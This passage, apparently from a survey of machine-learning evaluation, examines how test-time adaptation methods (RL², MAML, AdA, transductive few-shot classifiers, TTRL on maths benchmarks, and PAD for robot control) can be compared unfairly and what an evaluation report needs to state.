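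These agents did not practise on unfamiliar test tasks, but the change in rewards also affected agents that did. RL² did much worse with V1 than with V2, while MAML's results with either set were statistically indistinguishable from those of RL² with V2. McLean and colleagues think RL² did worse with V1 because it receives the raw reward as an input, so very large numbers go straight into its network. An agent like this observes the scale of the reward during the test.

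Papers also disagree about whether meta-reinforcement learning agents see the goal's coordinates in Meta-World. According to McLean and colleagues, the benchmark hides them. *METTA* (2026) shows them in ML10 and ML45, and describes this as the standard convention among the methods it compares. Practice can reveal the goal's location as well as the task when the goal is hidden, whereas an agent that sees the goal only has to discover the task. *METTA* uses the same convention for every method, so its comparison is fair in this respect, but its scores should not appear in a table beside results with hidden goals.

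### AdA: a score for each amount of practice

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) applied the RL² approach on a much larger scale. Its agent, AdA, acts in a simulated 3D world with rules it may have to discover, such as which two objects turn into a third when they touch. AdA trained for 100 billion timesteps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. It has a Transformer, which can use a long stretch of past experience, instead of a simple recurrent network.

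Each attempt at a task lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and AdA keeps its memory from one attempt to the next. The paper calls a single attempt a "trial" and the whole series an "episode", the reverse of Duan and colleagues' usage. A reader who sees that memory resets between episodes could therefore wrongly conclude that AdA is a frozen policy.

The team tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks from the training distribution. They gave it 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 13 attempts and scored only the last one. The one-attempt score is the zero-shot score, and the others show how much practice adds. With more attempts, AdA improved on over 80% of the tasks, and the largest gain came from the second attempt. Its zero-shot score matched that of an agent trained only for single attempts, so learning to adapt had not made its first attempt worse. Packer and colleagues' RL² agents had done worse as the number of episodes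 grew. AdA's results suggest that this happened because those agents were hard to train, not because carrying memory between episodes is a bad idea.

The tasks offer different amounts of reward, so the team divided AdA's reward on each task by that of a copy fine-tuned on the test tasks. The copy's reward is roughly what the agent could achieve with unlimited practice. A score of 0.8 means that AdA earned 80% of the copy's reward, not that it succeeded on 80% of the tasks. The reference point also depends on the agent, so if another laboratory used a fine-tuned copy of its own agent, a weak copy would inflate the agent's score.

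The team also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-made tasks. Both improved at a similar pace over repeated attempts. The human players reported lag in the game, which may have lowered their scores, so the rates of improvement are a more reliable comparison than the scores themselves.

According to the paper, results from its different sections shouldn't be compared directly, because the experiments used different model sizes, memory lengths and amounts of training. These settings were consistent within each comparison. Comparing scores from different papers requires even more care.

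### An ordinary agent with the same practice

A comparison between an adapting agent and a frozen one combines two effects. Let M be an agent trained by meta-learning and O an ordinary agent, with V_k again the score after k practice episodes. Then

V_k(M) − V_0(O) = [V_k(O) − V_0(O)] + [V_k(M) − V_k(O)].

The first bracket is the ordinary agent's gain from practice, and the second is the extra gain from meta-learning. Suppose M scores 70 after ten episodes and O scores 50 before any practice. If fine-tuning on the same ten episodes raises O's score to 65, practice accounts for 15 of the 20 points between them and meta-learning for the other 5.

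Some studies use a much weaker baseline. *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025) compares MAML with an untrained policy, so the gap reflects both adaptation at test time and everything MAML learned from the training tasks, which a policy might also have learned through ordinary training. *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025) comes closer to a fair test by giving every method the same number of recorded attempts to infer the task from.

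Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, directly compared meta-reinforcement learning with an ordinary agent that trained on many tasks at once and then fine-tuned on each test task. The meta-learning methods were RL², Reptile (a simpler relative of MAML) and PEARL, which adapts by summarising its recent experience without changing its weights. The researchers also trained agents from scratch on each test task.

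On CoinRun, every agent got 2 million timesteps on each of 20 new levels. The fine-tuned ordinary agent learned fastest and finished best, Reptile improved less, and RL² did not improve at all. On robot-arm tasks, ordinary fine-tuning did as well as Reptile and much better than PEARL. On five new Atari games, with 100,000 timesteps each, agents trained from scratch were competitive with all the pretrained ones, so earlier training on other games gave little clear benefit. PEARL began at about the same level as the other pretrained agents on the robot and Atari tasks but did not improve. A single score after practice could have made PEARL seem to adapt, when its ability came from its earlier training.

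These results seem to conflict with those of Finn and colleagues, who found MAML far better than pretraining and fine-tuning, but the two studies used different kinds of task. Finn and colleagues' robots could already run but had to find out which way to go. A single observation did not show this, and ordinary pretraining had trained them to run in conflicting directions. Mandi and colleagues chose tasks that an agent can recognise from one observation, so it has the information it needs but must learn the skill. They suspect that PEARL failed because it could always see which training task it was on, and so never had to learn to use its record of experience.

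The amount of practice also differed. Finn and colleagues' robots used 4,000 or 8,000 timesteps for each gradient step, against 2 million for a CoinRun level. Fine-tuning may need many timesteps to catch up with an agent trained to learn from a few episodes. Mandi and colleagues also note that they had few training tasks for the robot arm and Atari. They tested RL² only on CoinRun, where the screen shows almost everything an agent needs and remembering earlier episodes helps little.

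Their study supports using ordinary fine-tuning as a standard baseline, but it does not show that fine-tuning performs better at every timestep budget. RL² received as many timesteps as the other methods but did not benefit from them. This counts against RL² if the claim is about performance after 2 million timesteps. A claim about the first ten episodes would require both agents' scores from those episodes.

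## Support and query sets: learning from unlabelled test questions

The agents described so far learned from rewards. A system can also learn from the test questions alone, before it receives any answer or score. In image classification, this happened almost unnoticed through a standard network component that papers rarely mentioned. More recently, researchers have deliberately trained language models on unlabelled test questions.

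### A few-shot task in numbers

Few-shot classification tests whether a network can learn new categories from a handful of examples. A common benchmark, mini-ImageNet, has 100 classes of small colour photographs. Researchers train networks on 64 of the classes, tune settings on another 16, and test on the remaining 20.

Each test task uses five of those 20 classes. The network receives one labelled image per class (1-shot) or five (5-shot), and these 5 or 25 images form the support set. It then has to classify 75 other images, 15 from each class, which form the query set. Guessing would get 20% of them right. Evaluators average the accuracy over many tasks, and the network has to treat each task independently.

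The support labels are provided for learning, so a network that adjusts its weights to fit them is using them as intended. The query labels stay hidden until scoring. It is less clear how the network may use the query images, because it must look at each one to classify it but could also look at the other 74 first. *TaskNorm* (Bronskill, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes non-transductive from transductive systems by what each prediction depends on. Let D be the support set, x_1 to x_m the query images, and y_i the label of image i. A non-transductive system computes p(y_i | x_i, D), and a transductive system computes p(y_i | x_1, …, x_m, D).

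The transductive system has more information, because seventy-five unlabelled images can show how the pictures fall into groups, which is hard to see from one labelled image per class. This advantage is reasonable if the system's job is to sort a folder of photographs that arrive together, but a system that must answer each request as it comes won't have it.

### How batch normalisation let the query images in

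Batch normalisation is a layer that rescales the numbers inside a network, and it makes deep networks much easier to train. For each feature, the layer computes the mean μ and variance σ² over a batch of images, then replaces each value a with

a′ = γ(a − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

The model learns γ and β during training, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The result for one image depends on the other images in the batch. For example, with γ = 1 and β = 0, an input of 5 gives a positive output if the batch mean is 3 and a negative output if it is 7.

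Networks normally avoid this dependence at test time by using averages of μ and σ² stored during training. Stored averages work badly when each task has new classes with their own statistics. When Bronskill and colleagues used them with a simplified version of MAML, accuracy on 5-shot mini-ImageNet was 20.2%, no better than guessing. The original MAML code instead computes μ and σ² from the current batch, which during scoring is the query set. The query images therefore influence one another's predicted labels, although the network takes no gradient step on them.

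Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, measured how much this helped Reptile, a relative of MAML that they introduced. Reptile classified the queries either all together or one at a time. In the one-at-a-time test, the statistics came from the support images and the single query. The paper's MAML scores came from Finn and colleagues, who had tested MAML with the queries together.

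| Accuracy on mini-ImageNet (%) | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Reptile, one query at a time | 47.07 | 62.74 |
| Reptile, queries together | 49.97 | 65.99 |
| MAML, queries together | 48.70 | 63.11 |

Reptile gained about three points from seeing the queries together, even though each query set in this study had only one image per class. The gain is large enough to change the comparison with MAML. In the 5-shot test, Reptile seems to be level with MAML if it classifies one query at a time, but leads by 2.9 points when both methods see the queries together. (Its 1-shot lead is within MAML's margin of error.)

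Bronskill and colleagues tested how much MAML depended on the query batch. On 5-shot mini-ImageNet, its accuracy was 59.7% with all queries together, 30.3% with one query at a time, and 27.2% with one class at a time. A user who submitted single photographs would therefore get about half the accuracy measured with all queries together.

That drop exaggerates how much information the other queries provide, because the network was trained with full batches and then tested on a different kind of input. A better comparison is with a network trained not to use the other queries. Bronskill and colleagues proposed a replacement, TaskNorm, which combines the statistics of the support set with those of the single query image. Its best version reached 58.7% however the queries were grouped. The one-point difference from 59.7% is within the margin of error, though TaskNorm trailed by 3.1 points in the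 1-shot test. All these scores are slightly inflated because the researchers measured accuracy after each of ten gradient steps and reported the highest, which requires the query labels.

Seeing the queries together does not always improve accuracy. Prototypical Networks, which assign each query to the nearest class average, scored 65.5% on 5-shot mini-ImageNet with batch statistics and 66.7% with stored ones. On a larger and more varied collection of 13 datasets, TaskNorm ranked above the transductive version with both methods tested. Bronskill and colleagues asked researchers to label transductive methods as such in their papers, because readers cannot otherwise know that two methods had different information. They did not ask researchers to abandon these methods, some of which are designed to exploit the query set.

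### Fifteen images of each class

The standard query set also contains exactly 15 images of each class, and building it that way requires the labels. A method that processes the queries together can exploit this balance.

Suppose the classes are dogs, wolves, cats, cars and boats. A network that classifies each image separately gets everything right except five wolves, which it labels as dogs. It therefore labels 20 images as dogs and 10 as wolves, and scores 70 out of 75, or 93%. If the method also assumes 15 images per class, it can infer that at least five of the "dogs" are wrong. It relabels the five it was least confident about as wolves. If these are the five mistakes, its score rises to 100%, even though the network is no better at telling wolves from dogs.

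The same assumption does harm when it is false. If the query set really has 20 dogs and 10 wolves, and the network recognises all of them, the method will relabel five real dogs as wolves. Its score falls from 100% to 93%.

Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022), in *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning*, showed that the two best-performing methods of the time had such an assumption built in. PT-MAP fills in a table with a row for each query and a column for each class, and forces every column to have the same total. TIM has a softer version. One term in its objective is the entropy of the predicted class shares p̂,

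H(p̂) = log K − KL(p̂ ‖ u),

where K is the number of classes, u gives each class an equal share, and KL measures how far p̂ departs from u. TIM tries to make this entropy large, so it favours equal shares. The term has a legitimate purpose, because TIM also favours confident predictions and could otherwise achieve them by putting every image in the same class.

Veilleux and colleagues kept the total at 75 queries but drew the class shares from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares that sum to one. With their settings, the number of images in a class differs from 15 by about seven on average. They compared transductive methods with SimpleShot, which classifies each query separately and so is unaffected by the class balance. They also tested α-TIM, their variant of TIM that penalises uneven shares less.

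| Accuracy on mini-ImageNet (%) | 1-shot, equal classes | 1-shot, random shares | 5-shot, equal classes | 5-shot, random shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleShot | about 63 | 63.0 | about 80 | 80.1 |
| MAML | 51.4 | 47.6 | 69.5 | 64.5 |
| PT-MAP | 76.9 | 60.1 | 85.3 | 67.1 |
| TIM | 71.8 | 67.3 | 83.9 | 79.8 |
| α-TIM | – | 67.4 | – | 82.5 |

PT-MAP lost 16.8 points in the 1-shot test and 18.2 in the 5-shot test, falling from well ahead of SimpleShot to behind it in both. Its rule would produce losses of this size. Under these random shares, a method that divided the images equally among the five classes would get about 18 of the 75 answers wrong on average, even if the network recognised every image.

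TIM lost less, but Veilleux and colleagues had retuned the weight of its entropy term for uneven classes. They report that it lost up to 20% with the original weight.

Seeing the queries together still helped somewhat without the equal-class assumption. On the uneven tasks, α-TIM beat SimpleShot by 4.4 points with 1 shot and 2.4 points with 5 shots. PT-MAP's leads on the equal-class tasks were about 14 and 5 points, so the advantage looked two or three times as large on the standard benchmark.

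Even the uneven tasks give the method information that a real user might not have. *Towards Practical Few-Shot Query Sets* (2022) points out that standard benchmarks draw the queries from exactly the classes in the support set. A real folder of photographs may lack some of those classes and contain others.

### TTRL: training on an exam without its answers

A few-shot classifier at least has some labelled examples of each new class. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained language models on a test with no labels at all. (The ARC puzzles discussed later do come with worked examples.) Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, treats the model's most common answer as if it were correct:

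1. Sample 64 responses to a question and extract the final answer from each.
2. Take the most common answer as the label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every response with that answer and 0 to the rest.
4. Use 32 of the responses to update the weights, so that rewarded responses become more likely.
5. Repeat this for all the questions, many times, then score the model on the same questions.

The labels can change during training because the model votes again each time it returns to a question. If its answers improve, the labels may improve too.

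Zuo and colleagues applied TTRL separately to three sets of competition-style maths problems (AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500) and to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The scores are averages over 16 responses per question.

| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 | 35.6 | 46.7 | 29.1 |
| after TTRL | 40.2 | 68.1 | 83.4 | 27.7 |
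| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 | 23.3 | 48.6 | 30.8 |
| after TTRL | 10.0 | 32.3 | 63.7 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 | 57.8 | 82.3 | 48.1 |
| after TTRL | 46.7 | 69.1 | 89.3 | 53.0 |

TTRL training lasted 80 "episodes" on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, and 10 on MATH-500. If an episode is one pass through the questions, the model wrote about 154,000 responses to AIME and 320,000 to MATH-500 before its final test. The untrained model is scored zero-shot, whereas the TTRL model is scored after long practice on the same questions.

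TTRL did better than the simpler method of taking a majority vote over many samples without any training. On AMC, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy after TTRL was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of a vote over 16 responses before training. So TTRL did more than make the model settle on the answers it had originally favoured.

Zuo and colleagues also trained a model on MATH-500 with the real answers, which they call "RL (leakage)" and treat as an upper limit. TTRL came close to that limit. They present this as a strength of the method, which it is if the goal is only to solve the exam questions. But it should concern benchmark designers, because a rule against using test labels would still permit nearly the same gain as training on them.

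Some of the gain probably came from learning how to answer rather than from better mathematics. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level separately. Before training, the model got 25.9% of the easiest questions right but 36.3% of those at the middle level, a difference that mathematical ability can't easily explain. Its responses to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens (word fragments) and were limited to 3,072, so many may have been cut off before reaching an answer. After TTRL, they averaged 624 tokens and accuracy was 71.2%. On the hardest questions, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

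### Performance on questions outside the practice set

Zuo and colleagues used TTRL to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark at a time and tested it on the others. It improved on all of them, so TTRL does more than teach the model the answers to particular questions. But because the benchmarks differ in difficulty, these results don't show how much a model's score on the questions it practised on overstates its ability.

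In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) ran a more direct check by randomly splitting MATH-500 in half, training models on one half and testing them on both. Their version of TTRL first trains the model on a single labelled example. Across a range of small models, accuracy was only slightly lower on the 250 held-out questions than on the 250 training questions.

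The TTRL score on MATH-500 is therefore a fair estimate of how a model will do on similar questions after the same kind of practice. It doesn't estimate how the model would do without that practice, because even the held-out score was measured after the model practised on 250 questions from the same source. The AIME 2024 score is a less certain estimate, because the model makes many more passes through only 30 questions and so has more chance to fit those particular questions. Holding out half of the exam would leave too few questions for a precise test.

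The models may also have been trained on the test questions before TTRL began. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models could often reconstruct the endings of problems from older maths benchmarks, while a Llama model almost never could. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that such contamination makes reported gains from reinforcement learning unreliable, and its tests of Qwen2.5 cover MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. TTRL's largest gains were on these benchmarks with a Qwen2.5 model, and repeated sampling might help a model recover an answer it had partly memorised. Contamination is unlikely to explain all of the gains, since Llama 3.1 8B also improved by 15 points on MATH-500. But the size of the Qwen2.5 gains is weak evidence of how much TTRL would help on unfamiliar questions.

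### When the majority is wrong

TTRL works on some questions even when the majority answer is wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them also differed from the wrong majority answer, and so correctly received a reward of zero. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit".

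Despite the 92%, TTRL can still reinforce wrong answers. When the label is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer, and any correct response gets 0. Suppose 30% of the responses to a question give 12, 25% give the correct answer, 15, and the rest are scattered. TTRL rewards 12, so its share grows and it becomes more likely to win the next vote. Eventually, the model may stop giving the correct answer at all. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop and proposes checking answers with an external tool before using them as labels.

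*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how correct answers disappear during training. It reran TTRL on the three maths benchmarks and on AIME 2025, and added safeguards against this loss. In two of its comparisons, the safeguards raised average accuracy from 42.3% to 45.5% and from 57.6% to 59.7%. These modest gains suggest that ordinary TTRL was losing some correct answers that the models could have kept.

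Training can also collapse until the model gives the same answer to every question, because it then always agrees with its own majority and earns the maximum reward. Wang and Heckel saw this when they used TTRL without the labelled example on a benchmark of hospital cases. A small Qwen model diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses and was right 25.0% of the time. They prevented the collapse by first training on one labelled case, which taught the model enough about the task for its votes to be informative. TIM's entropy term is meant to prevent the same collapse in image classification.

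The number of questions seems to matter as well. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports that training on majority votes often helps at first and collapses if it goes on too long. It cites an experiment in which training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) likewise finds that small datasets prevent collapse, and so describes test-time training as a safe use of such methods. If so, a good result on a 30-question exam does not guarantee that the same procedure will work on one with thousands of questions. The dependence on size also gives evaluators a reason to fix the amount of training in advance, because deciding when to stop by watching the exam score uses the answer key.

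### Giving every model the same preparation

Language models can also differ in how they were prepared for a test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish training on the test data, which is cheating, from training on the test task. The second means using knowledge of the test during training, for example by including many multiple-choice questions because an important benchmark consists of them. They regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it makes models hard to compare.

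They compared 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. To separate the effect of preparation from that of size, they fitted the equation

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + noise.

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computation spent on its original training, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead in accuracy at equal computation. This lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

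Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models gained much more from this training, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

They tested this explanation by creating a lead artificially. They trained some of the older models on the task and left the others alone, which produced gaps of about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. The gaps vanished when all the models then received further training on the task. The remedy can therefore remove an advantage whose cause is known.

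Wang and Heckel use TTRL for the same purpose, so that evaluators need only one labelled example and the test questions. They argue that the choice of training data can otherwise decide the result. When they trained a small model separately on four datasets, its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points, while changing the labelled example in their method changed accuracy by less than one point.

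Wang and Heckel applied this preparation to a Qwen base model and to several versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published scores, the fine-tuned versions were 27 points ahead on average. After preparation, the gap almost disappeared, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a much stronger model, kept a lead. They conclude that much of the reported improvement in reasoning came from familiarity with the task.

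The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the scores before preparation come from other papers, which may have used different prompts and limits. One fine-tuned Llama model scored 46.3% on MATH-500 after preparation, below its published score of 50.0%, which suggests that the test conditions differed. But its base model rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, and different test conditions that shift scores by a few points cannot explain a gain that large.

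Preparing language models equally is like giving an ordinary agent the same practice as a meta-trained one. It shows what the models can do once they are all familiar with a task, so it is the right comparison for a claim about underlying ability. Someone who will use a model as it comes also needs its score without preparation, and for that use a newer model's 19-point lead on GSM8K is real. Wang and Heckel also warn that majority voting gives a poor signal for preparing models on tasks such as writing code, where two correct programs may look quite different.

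### What a support and query report must state

An evaluation report first needs to give the number of tasks and the number of classes, support examples and queries in each. If the model trains on the queries, the report also needs to give the number of samples and passes, since training without labels can still use a lot of data and compute.

The report should give the class balance of the queries and say whether the method assumes it. If the method assumes equal classes, a second score on uneven ones will show how much it depends on that assumption. The report should also say whether the system sees the queries singly or together and, if together, include a score with one query at a time. This extra run takes little compute for an image classifier, and would have immediately shown MAML's dependence on the batch. For a model that trains on exam questions, the equivalent is a score on held-out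 questions, or test-then-learn scoring.

Evaluators should also report what they reset, and when. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman used an optimiser that keeps running statistics about recent gradients, and they restored these statistics after evaluating on the test set so that no information could leak through them. Anyone reporting TTRL results should likewise say whether they restored the model's original weights before each new exam.

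Finally, researchers should report who chose the split and when. Wang and Heckel split MATH-500 into halves at random, but the one labelled example in their main MATH-500 experiments was an easy question from the benchmark itself. For AIME 2024 and 2025, they took the labelled example from the 2023 exam, which kept every answer to the scored questions out of training. If researchers try several splits, examples or training settings and keep whichever gives the best test score, the test labels have influenced the result even though the model was never trained on them.

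## Policies that keep training on their own camera images after deployment

TTRL can work through the same test questions many times before anyone scores its answers. A robot in an unfamiliar room instead receives one camera image at a time, often without a reward, and each image depends partly on what the robot has just done. But the robot can learn from the record of its own actions.

### Learning without a reward

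*Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir et al., 2020) introduced a method called PAD. Its neural network has three parts. An encoder, with weights θ_e, turns camera images into numbers called features. An action head, with weights θ_a, uses the features to choose an action. A prediction head, with weights θ_s, uses the same features for a self-supervised task, meaning one whose correct answers come from the data itself. When the agent controls a body, the task is inverse dynamics, which means predicting an action from the images before and after it. When the agent navigates a maze, PAD rotates an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the prediction head predicts the angle.

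Training minimises J(θ_e, θ_a) + αL(θ_e, θ_s), where J is the usual reinforcement learning loss, L is the prediction error, and α sets the balance between them. Without rewards, the agent cannot compute J during the test, but it can still compute L. At every timestep, the agent:

1. receives a new image and makes 32 randomly cropped copies of it;
2. measures L on these copies;
3. takes one gradient step on θ_e and θ_s to reduce L;
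4. chooses its next action with the updated encoder and the original action head.

Suppose the floor changes from grey to red, which shifts the features and makes both heads less accurate. If the encoder changes so that the prediction head works again, the new features may also suit the action head. This isn't guaranteed, because L does not measure success at the task.

PAD starts each episode from its original weights, and its score includes the steps before it has adapted. It therefore meets Kirk and colleagues' rule for zero-shot tests, even though its weights change at every step.

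### The same policy, frozen and adapting

Hansen and colleagues trained agents on nine simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, and then tested them with the colours of the scene changed. They compared PAD with an ordinary policy and with a frozen copy of PAD's network. Averaged over the nine tasks, the ordinary policy scored 467 out of 1,000, the frozen copy 489, and PAD 532. About a third of PAD's lead over the ordinary policy therefore came from training with the extra prediction task, and the rest from learning during the test. The gain from adapting on a single task was often no larger than the spread between training runs, but scores rose on all nine tasks.

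Adapting also helped on seven of eight tasks with videos playing in the background and on three of five with distracting objects. In the unchanged training environment, it lowered all nine scores slightly, by about 9 points on average.

The researchers then trained policies for a robot arm in simulation and moved them to a real arm without calibrating the camera. The arm had to reach for a red disc or push a cube onto it. In one test, a patterned tablecloth changed the view and added friction. In another, disco lights kept changing the colours. A separate set of simulated tests varied the physics.

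| Success rate (%) | Frozen | Adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Real arm, reach, plain table | 100 | 100 |
| Real arm, reach, tablecloth | 56 | 80 |
| Real arm, reach, disco lights | 88 | 92 |
| Real arm, push, plain table | 92 | 100 |
| Real arm, push, tablecloth | 64 | 88 |
| Real arm, push, disco lights | 72 | 84 |
| Simulated push, different object mass, size and friction | 72 | 82 |
| Simulated push, arm mounted elsewhere | 86 | 84 |
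| Simulated push, different arm speed | 70 | 78 |
| Simulated push, all three changes | 48 | 76 |

Each real-arm figure comes from 25 runs, so a difference of 4 percentage points amounts to a single run. Over all six real settings, the adapting policy succeeded in 136 of 150 runs and the frozen one in 118, which is much stronger evidence than any one row.

PAD also compared well with fine-tuning on rewards. Hansen and colleagues let the frozen policy collect 1, 10 or 100 episodes in the new colours, then fine-tuned it on them. On the three tasks they tried, fine-tuning on one episode made the policy worse. The fine-tuned policy beat PAD on one task after ten episodes and on two after 100. PAD had no practice episodes and no rewards, so the comparison favoured fine-tuning.

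Whether adaptation helped depended on the self-supervised task. In a 3D maze with new lighting, adapting by rotation prediction raised the score from −84 to 312, while adapting by inverse dynamics lowered it from 239 to −460. An operator without access to rewards could not have detected this drop during deployment. But adapting by inverse dynamics also lowered the score in the original training maze, from 585 to −416, so a test there before deployment would have revealed the problem.

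### Heavier augmentation, with nothing learned at test time

These experiments mainly compared PAD with domain randomisation, which trains a policy on many artificial variations of the environment. Training on 100 colour schemes gave an average score of 464 under new colours, about the same as ordinary training. Learning after deployment therefore looked better than training on more variations beforehand.

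Four months later, *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) presented a frozen policy that did much better. Its method, SODA, uses augmentation, which means altering training images without changing what the agent should do. One version passes each image through a random filter that distorts colours and textures, and another blends it with an unrelated photograph. SODA trains the encoder to give an altered image nearly the same features as the original, while the policy learns only from unaltered images.

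*Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) introduces SVEA, a method that uses both original and altered images to train the network that estimates future reward. It computes the targets for those estimates from original images only, because altered ones make the targets noisy and can destabilise training.

Both papers used five of PAD's tasks. The averages below include the frozen version of PAD's network from the original paper.

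| Average score on five tasks | Learns during test? | New colours | Video backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAD's network, frozen | no | 592 | 610 |
| PAD | yes | 652 | 660 |
| SODA, random filter | no | 850 | 583 |
| SODA, blended photographs | no | 826 | 810 |
| SVEA, random filter | no | 895 | 687 |
| SVEA, blended photographs | no | 889 | 848 |

PAD still scores 50 to 60 points higher than its frozen copy, but the better training methods add far more, so the most reliable policy in the table is one that stays frozen during the test. PAD used only random crops as augmentation, so it differs from SVEA in training as well as in whether it adapts during the test. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show how much a well-augmented policy would gain by adapting.

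Both later papers report the same PAD scores as the original, including the spread between runs, so PAD did not benefit from the newer training methods. Reusing published scores is common. *The Illusion of Progress?*, a critical study of test-time adaptation in vision-language models, lists duplicated baseline results and inconsistent settings among the obstacles to fair comparison.

Research on image classifiers suggests that the gain would be smaller. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) compared ten adaptation methods and found that their benefit depended heavily on the starting model. Strong augmentation in training left less for adaptation to improve. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) found that adapting can still improve models that are already robust, and recommended testing each method on the most robust model available. By that standard, the next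 test of PAD would compare a frozen SVEA policy with one that adapts.

Augmentation works best when the designer guesses roughly what will change. For example, the random filter helped SODA much more with new colours than with videos. Even with augmentation, SVEA's success rate in a simulated pushing task fell from 72% in the training environment to 48% across 25 environments with different cameras, colours, lighting and backgrounds.

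### Resets, order and the speed of change

A robot's successive images look alike, so what it learns from one should help with the next. Hansen and colleagues tested this by discarding each of PAD's updates after one step. Under new colours, the average score over nine tasks fell from 532 to 497, only 8 points above the frozen policy's score. Most of the gain therefore came from accumulating updates, so an evaluator who reset the weights after every image would have found almost no benefit.

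Longer episodes give updates more time to accumulate. With episodes ten times as long, PAD's advantage on the walking task grew from 15% to 44%. The relative gain rose on four of the seven tasks tested and fell on the other three.

The speed of change matters for a similar reason. Suppose adapting raises a policy's success rate steadily from 50% to 80% over 100 steps, and every sudden change in the scene sends it back to 50%. The same learning method then gives an average gain of 28.5 points if the scene changes every 1,000 steps, 15 points if it changes every 100, and 1.5 points if it changes every 10. A gradual change, such as fading daylight, may be easier because earlier updates stay useful. Alternating between two rooms could be harder, because what the robot learns in one may hurt its performance in the other.

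*Learning to Adapt to Online Streams with Distribution Shifts* (2023) tested this kind of adaptation in image classifiers, changing the type of image every 10, 100 or 1,000 images. One method, TENT, adjusts a network to make its predictions on a batch of images more confident. Another, TTT, uses a self-supervised task on each image, much as PAD does. The changes hurt both methods, but TTT did better than TENT when they were frequent. The paper suggests that TENT needs each type of image to last much longer than one batch. If the type changes every 10 images, a batch of 200 contains 20 stretches, and no single adjustment would suit them all.

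The order of the images can mislead a batch method even when the type of image stays the same. A batch from a shuffled stream contains many kinds of object, but a batch from a robot's video may contain 64 views of one mug, and batch normalisation would then treat the mug's features as if they came from the lighting. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* tests methods on both shuffled and time-correlated streams for this reason. A robot that acts on every image may not be able to wait for a batch. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) reports that many methods depend on large batches, and that stable optimisation is crucial when images come one at a time.

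Adapting also takes time, which most tests don't account for. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* scored methods on a stream of data that arrived at a constant speed, whether or not they had finished their updates. Under this rule, SHOT, a fast method from 2020, beat SAR, a slower one from 2023 that was the state of the art when speed was ignored. The same rule would suit robots, because their surroundings keep changing while they compute an update.

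### Choosing settings without seeing the answers

Every adaptation method has settings, such as how large a step to take and which weights to change. Researchers normally tune these on labelled examples, but a policy that adapts without rewards has none from its new environment. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* reports that poor settings lowered accuracy by as much as 64 percentage points. Tuning is especially difficult when updates accumulate, because a setting that suits the current batch also alters the model that will process the next one. Even with the best settings, none of the ten methods it covers could handle every kind of change in the data.

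Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, compared ways to choose settings with few or no test labels. Only one adaptation method worked well under every selection strategy, and it resets the model at every step. The only selection strategies that worked consistently used some supervision, either a few labelled test images or the original training data. Resets therefore protect a model from bad settings, but PAD's results show how much they can reduce performance when the settings are good. As a compromise, *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* proposes tuning on a separate set of image corruptions and keeping those settings for the test.

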